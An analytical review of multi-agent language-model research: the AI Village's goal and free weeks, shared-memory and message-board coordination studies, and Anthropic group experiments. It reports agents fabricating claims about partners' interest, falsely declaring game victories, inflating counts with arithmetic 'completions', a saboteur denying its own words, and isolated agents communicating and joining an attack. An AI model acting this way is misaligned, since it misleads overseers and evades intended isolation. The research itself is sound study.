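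The agents' next goal was to write a story and celebrate it in person with 100 people. It took them 33 days, and about 25 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco for a performance of their interactive science fiction. The agents had partly chosen this goal themselves. During the holiday before it, an organiser passed on several suggestions from viewers, said that a 100-person event was his favourite, and let the agents decide.

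The agents also lost time to paperwork when working on later goals. In July 2025 the organisers asked them to design a benchmark and test themselves on it, and the agents spent two weeks on documentation before the organisers told them to take the tests. During a week meant for debating, they stopped debating to document supposed software bugs, then found that they couldn't reproduce 48% of them.

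The agents also made false claims when their goal depended on persuading people. In October 2025, when the goal was to reduce global poverty, they built a website that checks which benefits a person qualifies for and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automatic, rejection. Kozobarich describes how the agents recorded the rejection in memory as proof of interest and eventually told others that Heifer's teams used the tool to check more than 100 million people. Tekofsky and colleagues at AI Digest searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. They don't separate cases that occurred under assigned goals from those in free periods, so the count can't show whether having a goal makes agents less honest.

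### Holidays

AI Digest gave the agents four holidays between May and August 2025, each a short break before the next goal. AI Digest's *Holiday* describes the first, in which o3 immediately started a hunt for odd Wikipedia articles. The hunt lasted about twelve minutes, and then the agents waited until o3 proposed a story to which each agent would add a sentence in turn. All four joined in and wrote more than 160 sentences over two days. The story began with four friends and a portal, and by the end it had moved on to "fertile voids" and "Cosmic Resonance Lattices". Copies of Claude Opus 4 drifted in a similar direction when they talked to each other, but these four agents ran on models from three companies.

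The August holiday went much the same way. The organisers had given the agents a tool for asking people to do physical tasks, and invited ideas for using it. Claude Opus 4 suggested an artwork visible from a satellite, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced this to a scavenger hunt. The agents then spent five minutes praising and expanding one another's ideas. By Kozobarich's account, their plan, which they called the Global Data Mosaic, came to include time capsules buried around the world, environmental sensors, surveys of civic infrastructure and a launch that followed the sun across 24 time zones. They spent two days unable to share a working link to an online form, until a person found the right address.

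The agents worked together on both projects from the start. One agent made a proposal, and the others accepted it and added to it. They had little reason to object, since they had no goal to judge the proposal against.

The agents kept making documents on holiday. In May an organiser asked them to stop, because whenever he checked on them, at least three of the four were writing Google Docs and usually getting stuck when they tried to share them.

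### Weeks of their own choosing

From August 2025, the organisers also gave the agents whole weeks to pursue goals they chose themselves. For the October week, they advised the agents not to all choose the same goal, and the agents took up different projects. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 made six pieces of generative art, o3 built a bot to fetch NASA's astronomy picture of the day, GPT-5 archived AI research papers, and Claude Opus 4.1 surveyed online learning sites. One attempt to make a set of charts together stalled when Gemini 2.5 Pro sent results from a different personality test than the one GPT-5 had prepared for.

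The organisers had also banned the agents from creating documents or spreadsheets and from tracking or reporting bugs that week. By the third day, Opus 4.1 was writing an "AI Ethics and Governance Framework 2025". On the last day, Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed four collaboration tools and reported critical bugs in all of them.

In December the organisers asked each agent to pick something entirely new, but the two Gemini agents returned to bugs and compiled an "Atlas of Friction", with entries such as "The Toast Blockade". After an organiser told them that nearly all such problems came from their own mistaken inputs, Gemini 3 Pro abandoned the atlas for a user guide, which included the law "The environment is stable. We are clumsy." AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) also describes Claude agents writing to people about philosophy while GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cleared their inboxes. This roughly matches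 the split one would expect from Szeider's solo runs, although the organisers had suggested the inboxes as a side-quest.

A month later the organisers tried something between an assigned goal and no goal by having the agents elect a leader to set the week's goal. The agents elected DeepSeek-V3.2. In AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!*, the group spends three days repairing an interactive fiction game and then starts a knowledge base.

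The agents worked together most closely during a week in February 2026 when nobody had asked them to. They started with separate projects, many of which recorded the village's past. One was a handbook that grew from 7 sections to more than 45 in a day. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 arrived, it started what became a series of 52 essays about how groups of agents fail. Then Claude Opus 4.6 started a log of events in the village's history, and about a dozen agents joined in.

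The agents were all adding entries to one file, so two of them could easily have used the same entry number or overwritten each other's work. To avoid this, each agent announced in the chat which numbers it was taking, fetched the latest version of the file before uploading its own, and announced when it had finished. The log reached 487 events. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) attributes the success to a concrete shared goal with clear criteria. If so, the agents gave themselves what an assigned goal would have provided. The October week had no such project, but it also had fewer agents, weaker models and advice to choose different goals, so the shared project may not explain the difference.

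The agents' focus on history was probably not a free choice either. The message that opened the week announced that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the longest-serving agent, was about to retire, and gave its record of 928 hours over 293 days. Few agents are likely to use what they wrote, since Kozobarich finds that they seldom go back to their onboarding guides, lessons and histories.

### Why documents and bugs?

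The organiser wouldn't have needed to ban documents and bug reports if the agents weren't writing them, so the bans are good evidence of what these agents fall back on, particularly since the agents went back to writing them within days. The same habits appeared during the fundraiser, the benchmark and the debates, when the agents had goals, so a lack of goals can't be the cause.

The models may have written some of the documents because they were trained as office assistants. Under the scaffold, each agent also loses most of its context every 40 actions, so it benefits from writing things down, and it has a Google account to write in.

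The bug reports start when an agent clicks in the wrong place, sees something unexpected and blames the website. In Binksmith's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved for a while after the organisers told it to assume first that it had made a mistake and it put this instruction at the top of its memory. The instruction lost its meaning over many rewrites, and the agent went back to finding bugs everywhere. As with Nachkov and colleagues' agent, the habit depended partly on what remained in its notes.

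### Two rooms in one month

Most free weeks differ from goal weeks in both date and instructions. April 2026 was an exception because the organisers asked #best to raise money for charity again while #rest could pick its own goals.

The agents in #best made a 29-page campaign site, two videos, two games and a poem, and raised $510 from 17 donors. They promoted the campaign mostly to other AI agents. On ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments, as Tekofsky (2026) reports in *More capable AI, less money raised*.

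The agents in #rest spent much of the time on a role-playing game that the village had built in March. According to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 became the room's first Level 20 Rogue, and Claude Opus 4.5 celebrated six million points of damage. GPT-5 completed a milestone after announcing for more than eight days that it was about to.

Agents in both rooms accumulated things they could count. The goal gave #best one number that the agents couldn't increase by working harder, because it depended on donors, and it stalled. The agents in #rest had control over all of their numbers. But the rooms also ran on different models, with the strongest in #best, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the goal.

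The organisers gave #rest assigned goals soon afterwards, and the counting continued. In late April they asked every agent to build an interactive world and keep expanding it all week. AI Digest's *Build your own interactive world!* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 raised the number of secrets in its world from 165 to 600,000 in two days, far more than any visitor could find. In June #rest had to beat as many games as it could. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran a program that did sums and logged more than two million "completions". According to AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026), an organiser objected that arithmetic isn't a video game, and the agents switched to old text adventures and finished sixteen games. The assigned goal mattered here mainly because it gave the organiser a standard for correcting the agents.

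### What the shared chat did

While the agents were planning their 100-person event, o3 mentioned a list of 93 contacts that didn't exist. The other agents agreed that it did, and each of them lost more than eight hours as a result. The agents ran for two hours a day, so this was more than four days of running time. Tekofsky blames sycophantic agreement. The agents ran on models from several companies, so this kind of conformity can occur among different models.

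An agent can also invent a contact list in a week with no assigned goal. In February 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to email 34 volunteers from the park clean-up, then discovered that it had no list of them. This time the error seems to have done little harm, because the agent found it before others had relied on it.

Discussion in the chat could also lead agents to abandon a true belief. During the March role-playing goal, some agents secretly played saboteurs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally revealed in the chat that it was a saboteur, and Claude Opus 4.5 noticed. Sonnet 4.5 denied having said so. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs, but Claude Opus 4.5 apologised for spreading unverified information.

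Tekofsky reports that in the games contest of August 2025, agents that copied others scored higher than they would have alone. The agents were competing to complete as many games as possible in a week, yet they announced in the chat which games were going well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave up on chess, solitaire, Sudoku and Minesweeper, followed Claude Opus 4 to the number puzzle 2048, and beat Opus 4's best score by 3,076 to 3,036.

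AI Digest tested this by repeating the contest without information-sharing in the chat. The agents stuck with whichever game they had chosen first. This test is the most informative in the village's record because the organisers changed one part of the set-up and kept the goal. However, Tekofsky doesn't report the number of reruns or their scores. Access to the chat also didn't guarantee that an agent would switch games. In the original contest, GPT-5 chose Minesweeper within a minute and played it all week at about the level of random guessing. The gains from sharing information were also small in absolute terms, since by Binksmith's count no agent completed a game.

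The two cases probably differ in how soon an agent discovers that it has copied a mistake. An agent that takes up 2048 sees its own score after a few moves, while one that believes a contact list exists can plan invitations for days without opening it. Tekofsky adds that in a few trials, a single agent working on a village goal was typically about as effective as the whole village, so the chat doesn't seem to add much overall, whatever it added in the games contest.

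### Separating the goal from everything else

The free periods all followed goal periods, and the agents brought unfinished work with them.

| Free period | Earlier goal | What carried over |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Sell merchandise | Attempts to fix T-shirts on sale in only one size |
| Late August 2025 | Complete as many games as possible | Claude Opus 4's games of 2048 and Opus 4.1's Sudoku puzzles |
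| October 2025 | Take personality tests | Charts of the scores, and a story with characters based on them |
| February 2026 | Clean up a park | Toolkits and playbooks for community clean-ups |

An agent could also carry a task from a holiday into its next assigned goal. After the August holiday, o3 believed that it had been working on a spreadsheet called the "Environment Matrix", and it spent nearly all of the games contest searching for the file. When an organiser told it to follow the goal, it played one session of 2048 and then went back to searching. Binksmith suggests that o3 had added the new goal to its memory without deleting the old to-do items. o3 was still looking the next week, when it had no assigned goal. In AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to*, the organisers reply that the sheet never existed, and o3 gets the other agents to help reconstruct it. o3 probably kept searching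 because of the same old to-do items, both with an assigned goal and without one.

AI Digest could remove this problem by copying every agent's memory at the end of a week and running two villages from that point, one with a goal and one without. The village currently has only one instance of most models, and Tekofsky acknowledges that observers can't distinguish a model's traits from the effects of one agent's accumulated memory.

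The group's membership also changed. None of the four agents that started the first fundraiser took part in the second. The newer agents were far more capable but raised about a quarter as much. Tekofsky attributes this mainly to a smaller audience, which shrank partly because viewers could no longer join the chat. The same goal can produce very different results a year apart, so a difference between a goal period in 2025 and a free week in 2026 is weak evidence of the goal's effect.

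The model-written summaries also contain errors. AI Digest's *Complete as many games as you can in a week!* (2025) names Claude Opus 4.1 the likely winner, with two completed games. Binksmith checked one of them, a tile-matching game, and found that the agent had declared victory without matching a single pair. Two summaries of the February week give different sizes for the event log. In one, it grows from 276 events to 413 on the first day of the sprint. In the other, AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire*, it ends that day at 93 and starts the next at 276, although the agents don't run overnight.

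Researchers can request the full logs to check such figures, or to count the hours that agents spent on documents in each kind of week. Until someone does, the summaries are weak evidence of how much the agents achieved in their free time. The organisers' messages are better evidence of the agents' habits, because people wrote them while watching the agents work.

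## When do agents coordinate without being told to?

Nobody told the agents in the AI Village to build their log of events together, but they knew about one another and had a place to talk. In other cases, each agent has its own task, no instruction to cooperate, and sometimes no information that any other agent exists.

Two studies from November 2026 tested agents that had not been told to coordinate. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave agents a shared place to save notes but described it to each agent as its own. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, gave agents a message board they were free to ignore. Both studies respond to an incident in July 2026, when roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated during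 evaluations began communicating, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

### Traces in a shared medium

Biologists faced a similar puzzle with insects. Theraulaz and Bonabeau's *A Brief History of Stigmergy* explains that each insect in a colony seems to work alone, yet the colony's work looks organised. In 1959 the zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé offered an explanation based on how termites rebuild their nests. When a termite adds material, the altered structure prompts that termite or another to add more. Grassé called this stigmergy, which now means coordination through traces left in a shared medium. Heylighen's *Stigmergy* adds that a trace has its effect regardless of who left it or why.

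A builder doesn't need to understand much. Theraulaz and Bonabeau describe a solitary wasp that builds a mud funnel over its nest in five stages, each prompted by the completion of the last. When an experimenter made a hole in the neck of a partly built funnel, the wasp built a second funnel on top of the first, because the hole resembled the one that normally prompts it to start building.

Some traces are the work itself, such as a half-built column that prompts others to finish it, while others are separate signals, such as an ant's scent trail. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) draws this distinction and extends the idea to software repositories and wikis. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code, annotations and task queues as possible media for groups of language-model agents. An agent that repairs a colleague's broken code is responding to the work, and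 one that acts on a comment reading "unfinished" is responding to a signal.

### Two halves of one product

In each of Abrahamsson and colleagues' trials, four agents running on the same model shared a key/value store. Two had short arithmetic problems that they could solve alone. The other two each had half of one computation and no way to work out the other half. At each of up to 20 steps, an agent could list the names of the store's entries, read an entry, write one, or submit its answer. The prompt described the store as "a persistent key/value store attached to this workspace", meant to save the agent from repeating intermediate work. It didn't mention other agents, and the entries didn't show who had written them.

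In one trial with GPT-6 Astra, an agent had to find $C_B$, the sum of the digits of 861298, and then report $C_A$ times $C_B$. It could work out that $C_B = 8+6+1+2+9+8 = 34$, but it didn't have the number needed to compute $C_A$. Its partner had that number, 659838, whose digits add up to $C_A = 39$, but didn't have $C_B$.

Both agents first listed the store's entries and found none. Each then saved its own half under the name given in its task. When they listed the entries again, each saw the name of the half it lacked and read the value. They checked the store once more and submitted $34 \times 39 = 1326$, the correct answer. The trial took less than three minutes.

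The other two agents were each looking for the eighth term of a different sequence, and both saved their answers under the name "eighth_term", so the later entry, 77, replaced the earlier one, 52. The agent that had written 52 then read the entry, noted that 77 was wrong, and submitted 52.

Abrahamsson and colleagues therefore counted trials with cross-agent reading, in which at least one agent read a value that another had written, and trials with joint success, in which both partners submitted the right answer. The table shows the results from their original laboratory, excluding trials spoiled by technical faults.

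| Model | Usable trials | A partner saved something | Cross-agent reading | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 50 | 50 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 | 48 | 50 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| GPT-5 nano | 49 | 49 | 45 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 49 | 34 | 26 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96 | 30 | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
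| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More expensive models didn't consistently do better. Claude Haiku 4.5 coordinated in every usable trial, while Claude Sonnet 5, from a higher tier, hardly ever did. Most of the variation comes from whether agents saved their half, because agents can't find what their partners haven't saved. Once an agent had seen another's entry in a listing, cross-agent reading nearly always followed, in 493 of 501 such trials across the original study and its replication. But saving wasn't always enough. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, partners saved something in 30 trials, but an agent saw another's entry in a listing in only three.

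### The sentence that made agents look twice

In a follow-up, the researchers gave some agents a store that really was private, keeping the prompt and tools the same. A colleague ran the same tests on a second version of the experiment, built independently from a written description. With a shared store, GPT-6 Astra's partners both succeeded in 49 of 50 trials in the original version and 47 of 50 in the second. With private stores, they succeeded in none of the 50 trials in either version.

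The design made that drop almost inevitable. Without its partner's number, an agent can only guess. An agent that always guessed the most common digit sum would be right about 6% of the time, and both partners would have to guess correctly in the same trial. The zeros still confirm that no information leaked by another route. The agents with private stores also kept looking for the missing value. In the original version, they used the store an average of 6.2 times each, compared with 5.0 when it was shared.

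Every prompt in the original study asked the agent to "check your workspace again before submitting". Removing that clause reduced GPT-6 Astra's cross-agent reading from 50 of 50 trials to 1 of 50 in both versions of the experiment.

The agents' timing explains most of the fall. All the agents looked in the store at the start, when it was empty, and a partner's first entry typically appeared one step later. With the clause, 99 of 100 partners in the original version and 97 of 100 in the other looked again after that entry appeared. Without the clause, none looked again, as some had already submitted an answer and the others just carried on. They also saved less, with at least one partner saving something in only 28 of 50 trials in the original version and 23 of 50 in the other.

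For GPT-5.4 mini, removing the clause cut the number of trials with cross-agent reading from 33 to 11 in the original version but had no visible effect in the second. The second version discarded many of this model's trials because the model returned several actions in one reply, which the software couldn't parse. About half of the rejected replies in the shared-store trials began with an instruction to save something, so the remaining trials under-represent the agents most likely to help their partners.

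The coordination was therefore only partly unprompted. Nobody asked these agents to cooperate, but the prompt included an instruction to look in the one place where cooperation was possible, at about the right time. The models that rarely coordinated could still use a partner's result when it was already there. When the researchers put both halves in the store before the trial began, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 48 of 50 trials in the original version and Gemini 3.7 Flash in all 50.

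The task also made coordination easier by naming the missing value. An agent that needs $C_A$ and sees an entry called "C_A" can easily tell which entry to read. In the replication, the colleague first tried wording that told each agent the other value was not given and invited it to choose its own names for entries. With that wording, GPT-6 Astra's cross-agent reading was 41 of 50, and joint success was only 13 of 50. The model also ran with a lower reasoning setting in those trials, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

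### Using a result and meaning to share it

An agent can use another agent's output without either of them intending to communicate. Abrahamsson and colleagues show that agents read one another's results and that this changed what they submitted. They don't show that any agent saved its half for another agent to find.

They argue that their data count against such an intention, because agents saved their results equally often in shared and private stores. When the prompt included the clause about checking again, GPT-6 Astra's partners saved their results in every trial, whether the store was shared or private. But the agents could not tell which kind of store they had, so an agent that wanted others to read its results would have saved them in both, as would an agent keeping notes for itself.

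The agents' recorded reasoning is more informative. Of the 381 partners that read another agent's entry in the original study, 21 mentioned another party in their reasoning, such as a worker who might have left the missing value. Fourteen of these ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and none on GPT-6 Astra. Twenty of the 21 mentioned the other party before seeing anyone else's entry, so they had probably inferred a partner from the wording of their task. Reasoning logs can leave out factors that affected a decision, but most of the 381 seem to have treated the store as a place to look up a missing variable. To test for intent, a researcher could tell some agents that others will read their entries and tell the rest that nobody will.

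Even cross-agent reading can be accidental. With the colleague's wording, it occurred in 17 of 50 GPT-5 nano trials, although the agents never listed the store's entries. They had mostly chosen the same generic names, such as "calc" and "temp", so an agent looking for its own note would find that another had overwritten it. Agents read entries they had not written to in only 2 of the 17 trials, and neither trial led to joint success.

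### A message board that agents could ignore

In Abrahamsson and colleagues' study, the partners couldn't finish their task without each other. Eichhorn and colleagues tested whether agents would communicate when they could submit an answer alone. They put five copies of a model in separate workspaces and gave each copy eight functions to predict without seeing the formulas. Each function turned six input numbers into one output, but only three of the inputs affected the output. The researchers built the functions by nesting and adding simple curves, such as sines, squares and bell curves.

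An agent could choose inputs and see the outputs, but only a fixed number of times for each function. The researchers called this its query budget. It then submitted a program to predict the output for new inputs. If MSE is the program's average squared error on a function, its score for that function is

$$s = \frac{1}{1+\mathrm{MSE}}$$

A perfect program scores 1, and one that always answers zero scores about 0.5. The prompt gave each agent a private objective, "the mean score across your tasks". In some runs, it also included a sentence stating that "a shared message board" was available, with the names of the tools for reading and posting. It contained no instruction to use the board and no information about who else might be there or what they were working on. The word "shared" implies other users, so these agents had a hint that Abrahamsson and colleagues' agents lacked.

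In the main comparison, the five agents had the same eight functions and eight queries for each. The researchers ran each of the 13 models ten times with the board and ten times without it.

| Model | Score without board | Messages per run | Change in score with board |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.679 | 35.4 | +0.104 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.652 | 27.7 | +0.113 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.629 | 28.5 | +0.315 |
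| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.617 | 4.8 | +0.012 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.615 | 4.6 | −0.006 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.600 | 6.9 | +0.015 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.583 | 8.2 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.582 | 7.1 | +0.023 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.577 | 0 | +0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.527 | 0 | −0.021 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.504 | 0 | +0.010 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.502 | 1.1 | +0.019 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.443 | 0 | +0.014 |

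Five agents with eight queries each could collect 40 observations of every function, so they had a lot to gain from pooling their observations. Nine of the 13 models posted something, but only three gained much. Argon's score rose from 0.629 to 0.943, which would mean its error fell by about nine-tenths if the error were the same on every function.

The models that did best alone tended to post the most. Ability can't be the only factor, though, because Opus 5.5 scored almost the same as Terra without the board but never posted. The two models that appear in both November studies behaved consistently across them. GPT-6 Astra coordinated readily, and Gemini 3.8 Flash rarely did.

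Two models aren't enough to show that willingness to coordinate is a stable trait. Both research teams also ran their models with little step-by-step reasoning, and Abrahamsson and colleagues found some evidence that this setting matters. In their replication, GPT-5.4 mini showed cross-agent reading in 22 of 30 usable trials with reasoning off, but in only 7 of 28 with reasoning set to low.

### Why Argon gained more than Astra

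Argon posted fewer messages than Astra but gained three times as much. Eichhorn and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra divide all 1,243 messages into short units and label each by its purpose. About 92% of Fable's units were statements, and none asked for information. Most Fable agents found an empty board, solved their functions alone, and posted a summary at the end, too late to help others much. Sol and Astra asked for and supplied data more often. Instructions to other agents made up 18% of Argon's units, about twice the share for Sol or Astra.

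In one pair of runs on identical functions, Astra's agents didn't share results until they had used seven of their eight queries for each function. Argon's agents began by planning how to divide up the work, even though each had its own score. One asked the others to "please HOLD your queries" until it had initial results, and they waited. They then tested different inputs. One agent proposed which inputs affected each other, two others built models of those effects, and another combined the models with everyone's data.

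Early planning should matter especially for copies of one model, which may all start with the same obvious test, such as setting every input to zero. The functions always give the same output for the same input, so five copies running that test would use five queries to get one observation. This may be why Argon gained so much, but the researchers' account of how agents used one another's contributions is based on a few runs, and no person checked the labels Astra assigned.

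### Do agents learn from one another as people do?

Eichhorn and colleagues took two predictions from research on how people learn from others. The first is that agents should seek more information from one another when their own observations are scarce, provided the others have something to offer. The second is that they should exchange more once they discover they have tasks in common.

Studies of people provide good evidence for the first idea. In *The evolutionary basis of human social learning*, Morgan, Rendell and colleagues (2011) tested 255 adults on simple computer tasks. In one task, people briefly saw pictures of apples at two sites, chose the site they thought had more, and then learned what others had chosen. They were more likely to switch to the majority's choice when they were less confident, and when the majority was larger or more united. Across the experiments, people also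 relied more on others when the task was harder or when learning for themselves cost more.

Eichhorn and colleagues tested both predictions by varying how many functions the five agents had in common and how many queries each agent could make. They used five models (Luna, Terra, Fable, Sol and Astra), and Luna never posted.

The results for shared tasks fit the prediction fairly well. All four models that posted messages posted more on average when their agents had functions in common, though the difference was statistically convincing only for Sol and Astra. With 16 queries per function, Sol's agents posted about 3.5 messages per run before first reading a message from another agent, whether or not they had functions in common. After that, they posted another 7.7 if they had none in common and another 31.8 if they had all eight. The agents didn't know in advance which functions they shared,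 so they seem to have tried communicating and continued when the replies were useful.

The results for query budgets were less consistent. Terra and Fable posted more when they had fewer queries, as predicted. Sol and Astra posted most with 8 or 16 queries, and less with only 4, when they needed help most. The share of Sol agents that read others' messages followed the same pattern. With all functions shared, it was 46% at 4 queries, 80% at 16, and 46% again at 32.

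Taylor-Davies (2026) offers a possible reason in *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*. In computer simulations, foragers learned which mushrooms were safe by eating them or with help from other foragers. Learning from others was most valuable when everyone could perceive a moderate number of the mushrooms' features. Foragers that perceived very few features had equally ignorant neighbours, and those that perceived nearly all of them didn't need help. Sol and Astra's agents might similarly have had too little knowledge to share at 4 queries and too little need for help at 32.

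But a shortage of data can't fully explain the result at 4 queries. Five agents with 4 queries each could have pooled 20 observations of every function, more than an agent working alone gets with a budget of 16. In the conversations Eichhorn and colleagues inspected at this budget, agents often asked for broad advice and reported their own approaches, but rarely asked for specific data or noticed that they had the same functions. They may have been bad at finding out what they could share.

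The comparison of 13 models also fits the theory poorly. If weak learners should depend more on others, the lowest-scoring models had the most reason to use the board, yet most of them stayed silent. They may have had little to offer, as Taylor-Davies's model allows. But then the theory can fit a rise, a fall or a peak in communication, depending on where the agents sit on the curve. A stronger test would be to predict the location of the peak before running the experiment.

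Research on social learning also mostly concerns when people use information, while Eichhorn and colleagues' main measure counts how often agents provide it, so posting may be closer to teaching. Taylor-Davies cites modelling by Fogarty and colleagues in which evolution favours teaching that disadvantages the teacher when the skill is neither very easy nor very hard to learn. In the message-board experiment, posting used some of an agent's text allowance but none of its queries, and one agent's success didn't reduce another's score, so the agents had little reason to keep their data to themselves.

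People often fail to benefit from others, too. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* reviews evidence that people consistently give too much weight to their own opinions, and *Risk perception is unlikely to drive underuse of social information* notes the same pattern in laboratory studies. In *Developmental differences in social information use under uncertainty*, participants gave another person's estimate an average weight of 0.37 and their own 0.63, though they relied more on the other person when they were uncertain. *Selectivity in social and asocial learning* describes an experiment by Mesoudi in which about three-quarters of adults chose to learn alone on a complex task, even though they earned money for doing well.

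By that standard, the ten models that gained little from the board are also human-like. But if using others and ignoring them both count as human-like, a general resemblance to people does little to explain why agents communicate. The research on people was more useful as a source of ideas about what to vary, and the effect of shared tasks is the best result to come from it.

### The note in the folder

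In a final experiment, Eichhorn and colleagues replaced the message board and its tools with a shared folder in the agents' workspaces. The prompt didn't mention the folder, but it did instruct every agent to explore its whole workspace. The folder contained a note from a fictitious "Agent 006", who asked others to post their data there so that they could look for matching functions.

In every run with 4 or 8 queries per function, Sol and Astra replied to the note, and they wrote more when the agents had functions in common. Terra wrote less, and Fable rarely wrote anything. Some Fable agents reasoned that the note was irrelevant or possibly untrustworthy, a sensible way to treat an unexpected message from a stranger. Of Luna's 150 agents, 149 came across the note and none replied.

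When the researchers left the folder empty, no agent tried to communicate. The agents that replied had received a direct request for help, and developers train models to respond helpfully to requests. Sol and Astra's participation was "voluntary" in that they were evidently willing to join an exchange without instruction from the experimenters, but there is no sign that they would have started one in an empty folder.

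Abrahamsson and colleagues' agents wrote to an empty store, but the prompt had offered it for saving intermediate results. An agent that finds an unexplained folder has no such reason to write to it. In each case where agents communicated or used one another's results, the researchers had given them a tool for writing or a message to answer. Neither study shows how often agents would look for a channel if nobody had provided one, or whether agents running on different models would find each other as easily as copies of one model do.

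### A reason to use one another

A private goal gives an agent a reason to use other agents, because they may have something it needs. An agent that must report $C_A \times C_B$ needs its partner's half. One that must predict a function can use its neighbour's observations of that function, but has little use for observations of a different one. Sol's agents wrote much more after making contact when they had functions in common, and the benefits of the board largely disappeared when everyone had 32 queries. Both results would be expected if agents used each other to improve their own scores.

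Every agent in both studies had a goal, so these results don't show that agents need one to coordinate. Agents without an assigned task still talked to each other in OpenLife and in Anthropic's conversations between Claude copies. On Moltbook, where most agents had nothing in particular to gain from each other's posts, they rarely returned each other's comments. This is consistent with the idea that goals sustain exchanges, but Moltbook's agents also had different models, schedules and instructions, which could also explain it.

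A direct test would keep the functions, the query budgets and the board, but tell some agents that they have no score and can do as they like. If Sol's agents then wrote no more when they had functions in common than when they didn't, the goal would probably explain the difference that Eichhorn and colleagues found. If they still compared data and built models together, solving a shared puzzle may be part of the model's default behaviour. Abrahamsson and colleagues could similarly give agents the store and the two numbers but no question to answer. An agent that still saved the digit sums would be doing so out of habit, though a partner could still use them later.

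## Does a shared goal make agents work well together?

The agents on the message board each had a private score. A shared goal should make cooperation easier, because each agent gains when its partners succeed. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) tested this in *s3* by training groups of four small agents on different rewards.

In one task, four agents each received a number from 1 to 99, and at least one agent had to submit all four numbers in order. Some groups trained on a team reward, which every member received if any member submitted the right list. In other groups, each agent earned a reward only for its own correct list. Groups with the team reward succeeded on 93% of test problems, compared with 13% for groups with individual rewards. Under individual rewards, sending a number helped only the other agents, so more and more agents waited to read the others' numbers first, and many eventually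 sent nothing. Under the team reward, about 80% of groups settled on one broadcast per agent.

In the other task, agents searched copies of the same maze for an exit, and the team reward made no detectable difference. Any agent could reach the exit alone, and reports from the others helped it get there.

The shared reward therefore mattered when an agent held something that only the others could use. Jha and colleagues studied only two tasks, with one training run per condition. They also used the reward to train the agents, which probably shapes behaviour more than stating the goal in a prompt, as most experiments with shared goals do.

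### Forty-five agents looking for flaws

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a group of 45 agents that searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. Each agent had its own virtual machine, but they all had the same prompt and shared a forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular sections of the code.

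With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. But the group generated 27 million tokens (the word fragments that a model writes), while the independent agents generated 6.5 million. The group found flaws at a roughly constant rate, so it would have found about 64 in its first 6.5 million tokens. About half of the flaws it found were outside the core directories where the independent agents had to look. That leaves about 32 to compare with the independent agents' 21, and chance could explain the difference. Anthropic also considers the two methods comparable per token when they search the same area.

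Most of the group's apparent advantage came from running longer and being free to look anywhere, neither of which requires communication. To measure the forum's contribution, Anthropic would have to give independent agents the same freedom. Those agents might do worse than the group, since without a forum they could all pick the same few files.

Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, and Anthropic describes the methods as largely complementary. But the independent agents had only 21 finds that the group could have matched, and the group matched more than half of them. If the group found the same share of all discoverable flaws in the core directories, its roughly 133 finds there imply a total of about 230. The true total is probably higher, because both searches would tend to find the easiest flaws. The overlap was therefore small mainly because the independent agents found so few of the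 discoverable flaws.

The agents in the group built tools for themselves and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. But they hardly depended on one another, because an agent that missed a flaw didn't spoil anyone else's work.

### Building a game together

Agents usually depend more on each other's work in software projects. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a browser. Each agent worked in its own virtual machine and submitted its changes as pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into the shared version. Anthropic measured the fraction of pull requests that the agents merged.

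It also measured how much code they shared. If an agent wrote a proportion $w_f$ of file $f$, other agents wrote $1-w_f$ of it. The agent's code-sharing score is the average of $1-w_f$ over its files, weighted by its own contribution to each:

$$\frac{\sum_f w_f\,(1-w_f)}{\sum_f w_f}$$

An agent that wrote all of one file and a fifth of another scores $0.16/1.2$, or about 0.13, while an agent that wrote a fifth of every file it touched scores 0.8.

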